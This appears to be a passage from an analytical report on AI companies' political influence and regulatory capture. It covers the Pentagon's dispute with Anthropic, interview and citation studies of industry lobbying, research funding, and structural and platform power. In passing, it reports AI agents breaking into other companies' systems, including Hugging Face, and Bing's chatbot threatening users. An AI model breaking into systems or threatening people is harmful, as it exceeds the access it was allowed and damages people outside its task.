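The other reading is that Trump's officials reward loyal companies and punish disloyal ones. Besides the $25 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, MAGA Inc. has received a combined $12 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders since Trump's second inauguration, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had publicly opposed the administration on state AI laws, and David Sacks had attacked the company months before the Pentagon dispute. This wouldn't be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the pressure would come from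 the politicians. The public would still lose, since officials might excuse a dangerous model from a friendly company or restrict a safe one from a critic. Companies might also stop disclosing accidents if they expected officials to use the information selectively.

Telling these interpretations apart would require comparing companies that behaved alike. Suppose two models score the same on the government's hacking test, but only one developer has donated to the president's allies. Favoritism is the likely explanation if officials restrict only the non-donor's model and can't give a technical reason, but probably not if they restrict both. It would also help to know whether officials wrote down their standard before they knew which company would fail it.

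The public evidence of political punishment is strongest in the Pentagon dispute. Lin found that the government had retaliated, although the appeals court saw an adequate security reason under the other statute. The evidence is much weaker for the FTC and the NSA. OpenAI received a subpoena despite Brockman's $25 million, and the reported request to pause research went to both companies. Both had also admitted that their agents broke into other companies' systems, which is reason enough to investigate them first.

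The June directive is harder to classify. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, but the administration hasn't published the standard it applied, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's model should have received the same order.

Departments within the administration also disagree with one another. In September the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described officials as divided over the company. Some apparent favoritism may be the result of such disagreements.

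### Did Anthropic claim a veto over military policy?

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy. In a post on a conservative legal blog, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) wrote that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The worry is as much about democracy as about war, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. People who object to corporate power should be uneasy when a company decides what an army may do.

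Still, a company that refuses to sell on certain terms has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it went to OpenAI. A refusal would come close to a veto if only one company had a capability the military needed, or if every capable company refused together. Either could happen because there are so few frontier AI developers. The companies would then have structural power, whether or not the public agreed with their limits.

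The veto argument also supports some of the government's measures better than others. It justifies ending the contract, since the military shouldn't depend on software whose terms it can't accept. It gives some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work, where the same restrictions could cause the same problem. It does little to justify telling every civilian agency to stop using Claude, or forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

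Congress could take the decision away from the Pentagon and AI companies by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought, and a supplier that disagreed with them could decline the contract.

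## What does research show about concentrated political power in the technology sector?

Researchers have good evidence that technology companies influence which AI rules officials consider, some evidence that the companies influence what officials know, and much less evidence that this influence has changed particular laws. The government can defeat a single AI company, as it did with Anthropic in 2026, but that doesn't show how much power the industry has as a whole.

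### What AI policy experts said in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews with AI policy experts, one of them with a group. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They found interviewees through relevant institutions, lists of AI policy experts, Google searches and referrals. They sought a range of political views but contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five were with academics and other researchers, six were with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four were with European experts.

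The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Two members of the team labeled the transcripts separately, and the other two settled any disagreements.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example the experts gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI arms race |
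| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university labs and research centers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund friendly candidates |

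Agenda-setting took several forms. One researcher said that attention to text and image generators lets companies avoid questions about police and military uses of AI. Others worried that companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments set the agenda for regulation, and that companies use them to persuade policymakers they are already developing AI thoughtfully. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared debating them to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

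Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at the time, but many were concerned about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI rules to hurt competitors, as David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. One expert said the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars.

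The table counts the interviews in which experts identified a channel as important. It doesn't measure how much the channel changed policy. The experts were not a random sample, so 15 out of 17 doesn't mean that 88 percent of AI policy experts would agree. They also chose from a list the researchers gave them. An industry lobbyist might have ranked the channels differently, or objected that "agenda-setting" is an unfriendly name for making an argument.

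### What has changed since those interviews

In early 2024 nobody was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States. One expert reasoned that developers had no interest in using regulation to keep competitors out because they had not yet commercialized their products. That reason no longer holds, since developers now have large businesses to protect. California, New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws that affect them.

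Donations would probably rank higher today. The venture firm in the table is Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later helped finance Leading the Future.

Another channel, industry consensus, has probably weakened. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that it was "by far the biggest channel of influence," because governments tend to defer to an industry when its companies agree. The leading AI developers have since disagreed publicly about state laws, audits and export controls, so an official can now find a large AI company on either side of most questions.

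In 2026 Birhane and colleagues urged policymakers and the public to treat the capture of AI regulation as "an emergency." The contrast with the 2024 interviews isn't evidence that capture spread in between, because Birhane and colleagues looked for mechanisms of capture in news articles rather than asking experts whether policy as a whole was captured. The two studies had similar findings on how companies exert influence. The two most common categories in the news articles were the framing of public debate, which is close to agenda-setting, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws.

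### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

Many people worry that AI companies will get the rules they want because they know more than their regulators. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one way this could happen, which she called information capture. Companies submit so much technical material that an agency struggles to process it, and opponents with fewer resources can't keep up.

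Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related dockets, the files an agency opens when it proposes a rule or asks for information. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, supplementary attachments and anything shorter than two pages.

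The researchers then used a language model to extract citations, including links, footnotes and entries in reference lists. They checked the model against 101 comments they had labeled by hand. It found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, depending on their form, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. They sorted the commenters by type and compared how much each type cited in comments of the same length.

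| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business | Approximate citations in a comment of average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

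The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as earlier researchers had found in the food industry, but they found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 percent of those examined, made more than half of the self-citations. Thirteen of these commenters were civil society organizations and ten were businesses.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's account, at least for public comments on AI. If companies were overwhelming agencies with studies, their comments should contain more citations than universities' comments, but they contain fewer than half as many.

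Tran and colleagues add that the low numbers conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking." That criticism is only partly fair, because a group that wants a new rule has to show that there is a problem, while a company that wants no rule can simply say that nobody has shown one. Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because those groups cite many kinds of sources. But the researchers didn't record what each comment argued for, and a comment that cites many sources can still be one-sided.

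### Ways to control information without citing anything

This result doesn't rule out several other forms of information capture. A company can withhold what it knows, as nine of the 17 interviews described, and a count of citations can't detect a test result that the company never released. Companies can also present their evidence in private meetings. In a public comment, an engineer can describe a company's own data without citing a source, and the agency may find that more useful than ten journal articles.

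Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a possible division of labor. A company can write a short letter about its experience and leave the legal argument to an association it helps fund. The "business" category covers firms of every kind, so its averages may not describe OpenAI or Google.

The researchers also did not measure whether any of the citations changed an agency's decision. They mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to protect themselves in court.

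### Who pays for AI research

University comments could also carry industry influence if companies paid for the research that universities cite. In a 2020 study called *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they looked at had at some point received money from a big technology company or worked for one. They compared these ties to the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and asked readers to imagine a major health policy conference paid for largely by cigarette companies.

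Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use the Abdallas' findings in a wider argument. They point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also object to an article in which 17 researchers asked for strong evidence before governments commit to major AI rules. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies.

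In addition to any funding they receive, academics often depend on companies for access to the computers needed to study the largest models, because universities usually can't afford them. One expert told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favors research useful to the computers' owners.

Funding doesn't prove bias, and "at some point" could include a single award many years ago. The Brookings Institution receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, yet in 2023 it published a paper by Vipra and Korinek, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, which suggested that the government may need to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities. One expert in the 2024 interviews recalled standing among fierce critics of corporate influence at a conference and learning that many of them had once been affiliated with DeepMind.

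However, companies can skew a body of research without changing any researcher's opinion. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies may simply support people whose sincere views already suit them. Suppose 50 researchers think AI's risks are exaggerated and 50 think they are serious, and each writes one paper a year. A company then gives 30 members of the first group enough money and computing power to write two each. The first group now publishes 80 papers and the second 50, so 62 percent of the papers play down the risks, even though opinion is still evenly divided and every researcher is writing honestly.

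Proving bias would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question, which neither the Abdallas' count of ties nor the list of conference papers does. One finding also suggests that the tobacco comparison is imperfect. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier study in which opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research without peer review. But in the AI comments, businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite research that had not yet passed peer review, once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

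Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is about delay. They ask readers to match three passages to their sources: a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, and a 1990 paper against climate action. All three ask for better evidence before the government acts. The similar wording doesn't show bad faith, since sometimes the evidence is thin. But companies hold much of the evidence about AI, and they don't have to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

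Casper and colleagues conclude that the first AI rules should be ones that produce evidence. If they are right, California's legislators lost more than a check on developers when they cut the audits from SB 53. The audits would also have given later legislators better evidence than the companies' own accounts.

### Power that doesn't need a lobbyist

A company with structural power can influence a decision without contacting anyone. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this process a "punishing recoil mechanism." Politicians expect businesses that dislike a law to invest less or move away, and they fear that voters will blame them for the lost jobs. They therefore drop the law or never propose it.

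Suppose a governor is considering strict audits of AI developers while one developer is choosing a site for an office with 2,000 jobs. The developer has structural power if the governor drops the audits without hearing from it, because the office might go to Texas. No one else would know why the governor did this unless the governor told them. Ordinary lobbying, such as a request from the developer's lobbyist to drop the audits, may leave a filing, a calendar entry or an email.

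This makes structural power easy to allege but hard to prove. Critics of the idea have long pointed out that businesses often lose political fights, which they shouldn't if governments fear them so much. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) describes how scholars, in response, now treat structural power as a mutual dependence that varies by country, period and firm. Businesses need governments too, and either side can be more powerful.

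For AI, dependence on technology may matter more than dependence on jobs. oiip's *Infrastructural Capture* argues that large technology companies now supply the digital infrastructure and computing capacity that the federal government runs on. Each contract makes the government more dependent, which gives the companies more leverage over the next one.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this argument. The department could turn to OpenAI, so it didn't depend on a single supplier, but it kept using AI. The industry as a whole may have a great deal of structural power, but each company's is limited as long as several can do the same work.

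### Why AI money and computing are concentrated

Vipra and Korinek explained in 2023 why the market for the most capable models tends toward concentration. Training a model is expensive, but each use afterward costs very little. If a model costs $1 billion to train and 1 cent to answer a question, a company that answers 10 billion questions spends 11 cents on each, while one that answers 100 billion spends 2 cents. The larger company can charge less and still have more to spend on its next model. Scarce talent, data and computing power also make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

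AI development is so far concentrated in a small group of companies rather than a single monopoly. *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), identifies the main companies in mid-2025 as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group is smaller than this list suggests, since Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, although OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. Few investors can cover losses that large, and several that can are companies that also rent computing power to AI developers.

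AI-related capital spending drove roughly half of US economic growth after inflation in the first half of 2025, according to Araz Taeihagh, a public policy scholar quoted in NUS's *Big Tech Doesn’t Just Build the Tools, It Shapes the Rules*. That estimate probably overstates the economy's dependence on AI spending, because many of the chips were imported and imports don't add to a country's output. Even so, a president who wants growth has a good reason not to alarm the companies doing the spending, whether or not any of them has donated to him.

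Vipra and Korinek note that concentration could benefit safety, because a developer with few rivals is under less pressure to release a model early and may spend more on testing. But they also warn that concentration can lead to more regulatory capture. They want the government to set quality and safety standards, because a company with few rivals is also under less pressure to serve its customers well.

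### Artificial Power and its critics' problem

Brennan and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument in AI Now's report. They think the public spends too much time debating whether particular products are good or bad, and would rather ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. In their view, a few dominant firms have defined the field of AI. Those firms owned the most data and computing power when researchers discovered, around 2012, that larger models performed better, and the idea that "bigger is better" has dominated the field since.

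The report's best evidence is about dependence between companies. When a court in the government's antitrust case against Google considered making the company sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even the best-known AI startup needs an established company's infrastructure to reach customers.

The business forecasts in the AI Now Institute's report have aged badly. The report said that no profitable uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon," called the market a bubble, and doubted that the systems worked well enough to be useful. AI companies' revenue has grown enormously since then, and their models can do far more. Some of the report's political argument doesn't depend on those forecasts. In the chapter *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the institute argues that the largest companies have tied their futures to government investment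 and national dominance, so that they gain even if AI disappoints. If AI succeeds, officials will depend on the companies even more.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, apply political scientist John Kingdon's standard theory of policy change to generative AI. In this theory, change becomes likely when a problem that people recognize, a workable solution and a favorable political mood are present at the same time. Different people usually supply each one. For example, academics and journalists draw attention to problems, while consultants and administrators work out solutions. Khanal and colleagues argue that the largest technology companies are now active in all three areas and also control the technology. The release of ChatGPT strengthened these companies because it made every government want an AI policy, and they were among the few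 who could explain the technology.

A second paper by Khanal and colleagues, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, calls such companies "super policy entrepreneurs." Taeihagh said the team had expected more clashes between the companies and governments but found "symbiosis." The events of 2026 only partly fit that description. The administration and the developers worked together on testing and on the September accord, but the blacklist is hard to reconcile with symbiosis. The theory is hard to test because almost anything a large company does can count as activity in one of Kingdon's three areas.

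### When customers defend the company

Some technology companies also draw political strength from customers who rely on their services every day and would be furious to lose them. Culpepper and Thelen call this *platform power*. While a politician who regulates a steel company may worry about jobs, one who threatens next-day delivery has to worry about everyone who uses it.

Surveys in 2018 showed public support for technology companies. Technology was the most trusted industry in a large international survey, at 74 percent, and no other industry scored above 62. In a Pew survey the same year, 56 percent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39 percent wanted the government to do it.

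Companies can use this goodwill to apply political pressure. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California* mentions that Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. One expert in the 2024 interviews feared that AI companies would copy Uber and send political appeals directly to their users.

According to Culpepper and Thelen, platform power fails when customers discover that the company's interests conflict with theirs, or when an event makes people think as citizens rather than as shoppers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big platforms, and the outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law that companies had been lobbying against. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' personal data, and California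 then passed a privacy law within a week of its drafting.

AI companies have some platform power, since many people now use chatbots for work and advice. But it is probably weaker than Amazon's or Google's was, because someone who loses one chatbot can switch to another in a minute. The companies have also given people several reasons to think as citizens rather than as customers. A data center may affect the electricity and water of neighbors who never use the product, and a break-in by an AI agent, like the one at Hugging Face, harms people who aren't the developer's customers.

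### What happens when the public is watching?

In a 2011 book, Culpepper argued that business does best in politics when an issue is technical and few voters follow it, conditions he called "quiet politics." Officials then need the companies' expertise and don't lose votes for siding with the industry, so companies prefer private meetings with regulators to public hearings. When voters start to care, a politician can gain by opposing the company, and its expertise matters less.

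If this theory holds for AI, companies should have won more often before AI became a prominent issue than afterward, and at any given time they should do better in decisions that few people notice. We can check both predictions against the record of the past two years.

| Decision | How public it was | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House vote on a moratorium on state AI laws, May 2025 | One provision in a huge bill | Passed |
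| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | A separate vote after open opposition from governors | Failed |
| Final amendments to California's SB 53, 2025 | Private talks and a closed committee process | Legislators removed the audits |
| Rewriting of New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Negotiations between the governor and the sponsors | The ban on releasing unsafe models disappeared |
| Preemption in the defense bill, December 2025 | An open fight in Congress | Republicans dropped it |
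| Trump's order on testing, May 2026 | Private phone calls | Trump postponed it, then shortened the review period |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A televised event, but the companies wrote the text | No enforcement |
| Data center ballot measures, November 2026 | Popular votes | Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 |

The prediction about quiet decisions fits the evidence well, most clearly in the case of the moratorium. The Senate voted 99–1 against it a year before AI became a major election issue, which suggests that attention to a particular decision matters more than attention to AI in general.

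The evidence fits the theory's prediction about timing less well. As the theory predicts, after the break-ins of summer 2026 Newsom signed laws on independent audits, the Federal Trade Commission sent its subpoenas, and senators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. But Illinois had already passed its audit law in May, Congress still hasn't enacted a safety statute, and Trump accepted an accord without enforcement when voters were most worried. A supporter of the theory could reply that the accord was quiet politics because executives wrote it in private. That reply is reasonable, but if supporters can classify the same event as quiet or loud depending on the result, the theory doesn't predict much.

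Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The break-ins made AI more prominent and gave legislators a good reason to want stricter rules, so nobody can tell from this record whether politicians were responding to public attention or to the danger itself. Similarly, the state officials whose opposition made the moratorium famous might have defeated it even if the public had never heard of it.

A fairer test would compare provisions within one bill. Researchers could list every safety requirement in a state's first draft, count how often newspapers mentioned each one before the final vote, and see which survived. If the theory is right, the requirements that reporters ignored should be the ones companies weakened, even when they were no more expensive than the rest. In SB 53, for example, legislators kept the requirement to publish safety plans, the best-known part of the bill, but narrowed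 the duty to report stolen model weights, which few people outside the field would have understood.
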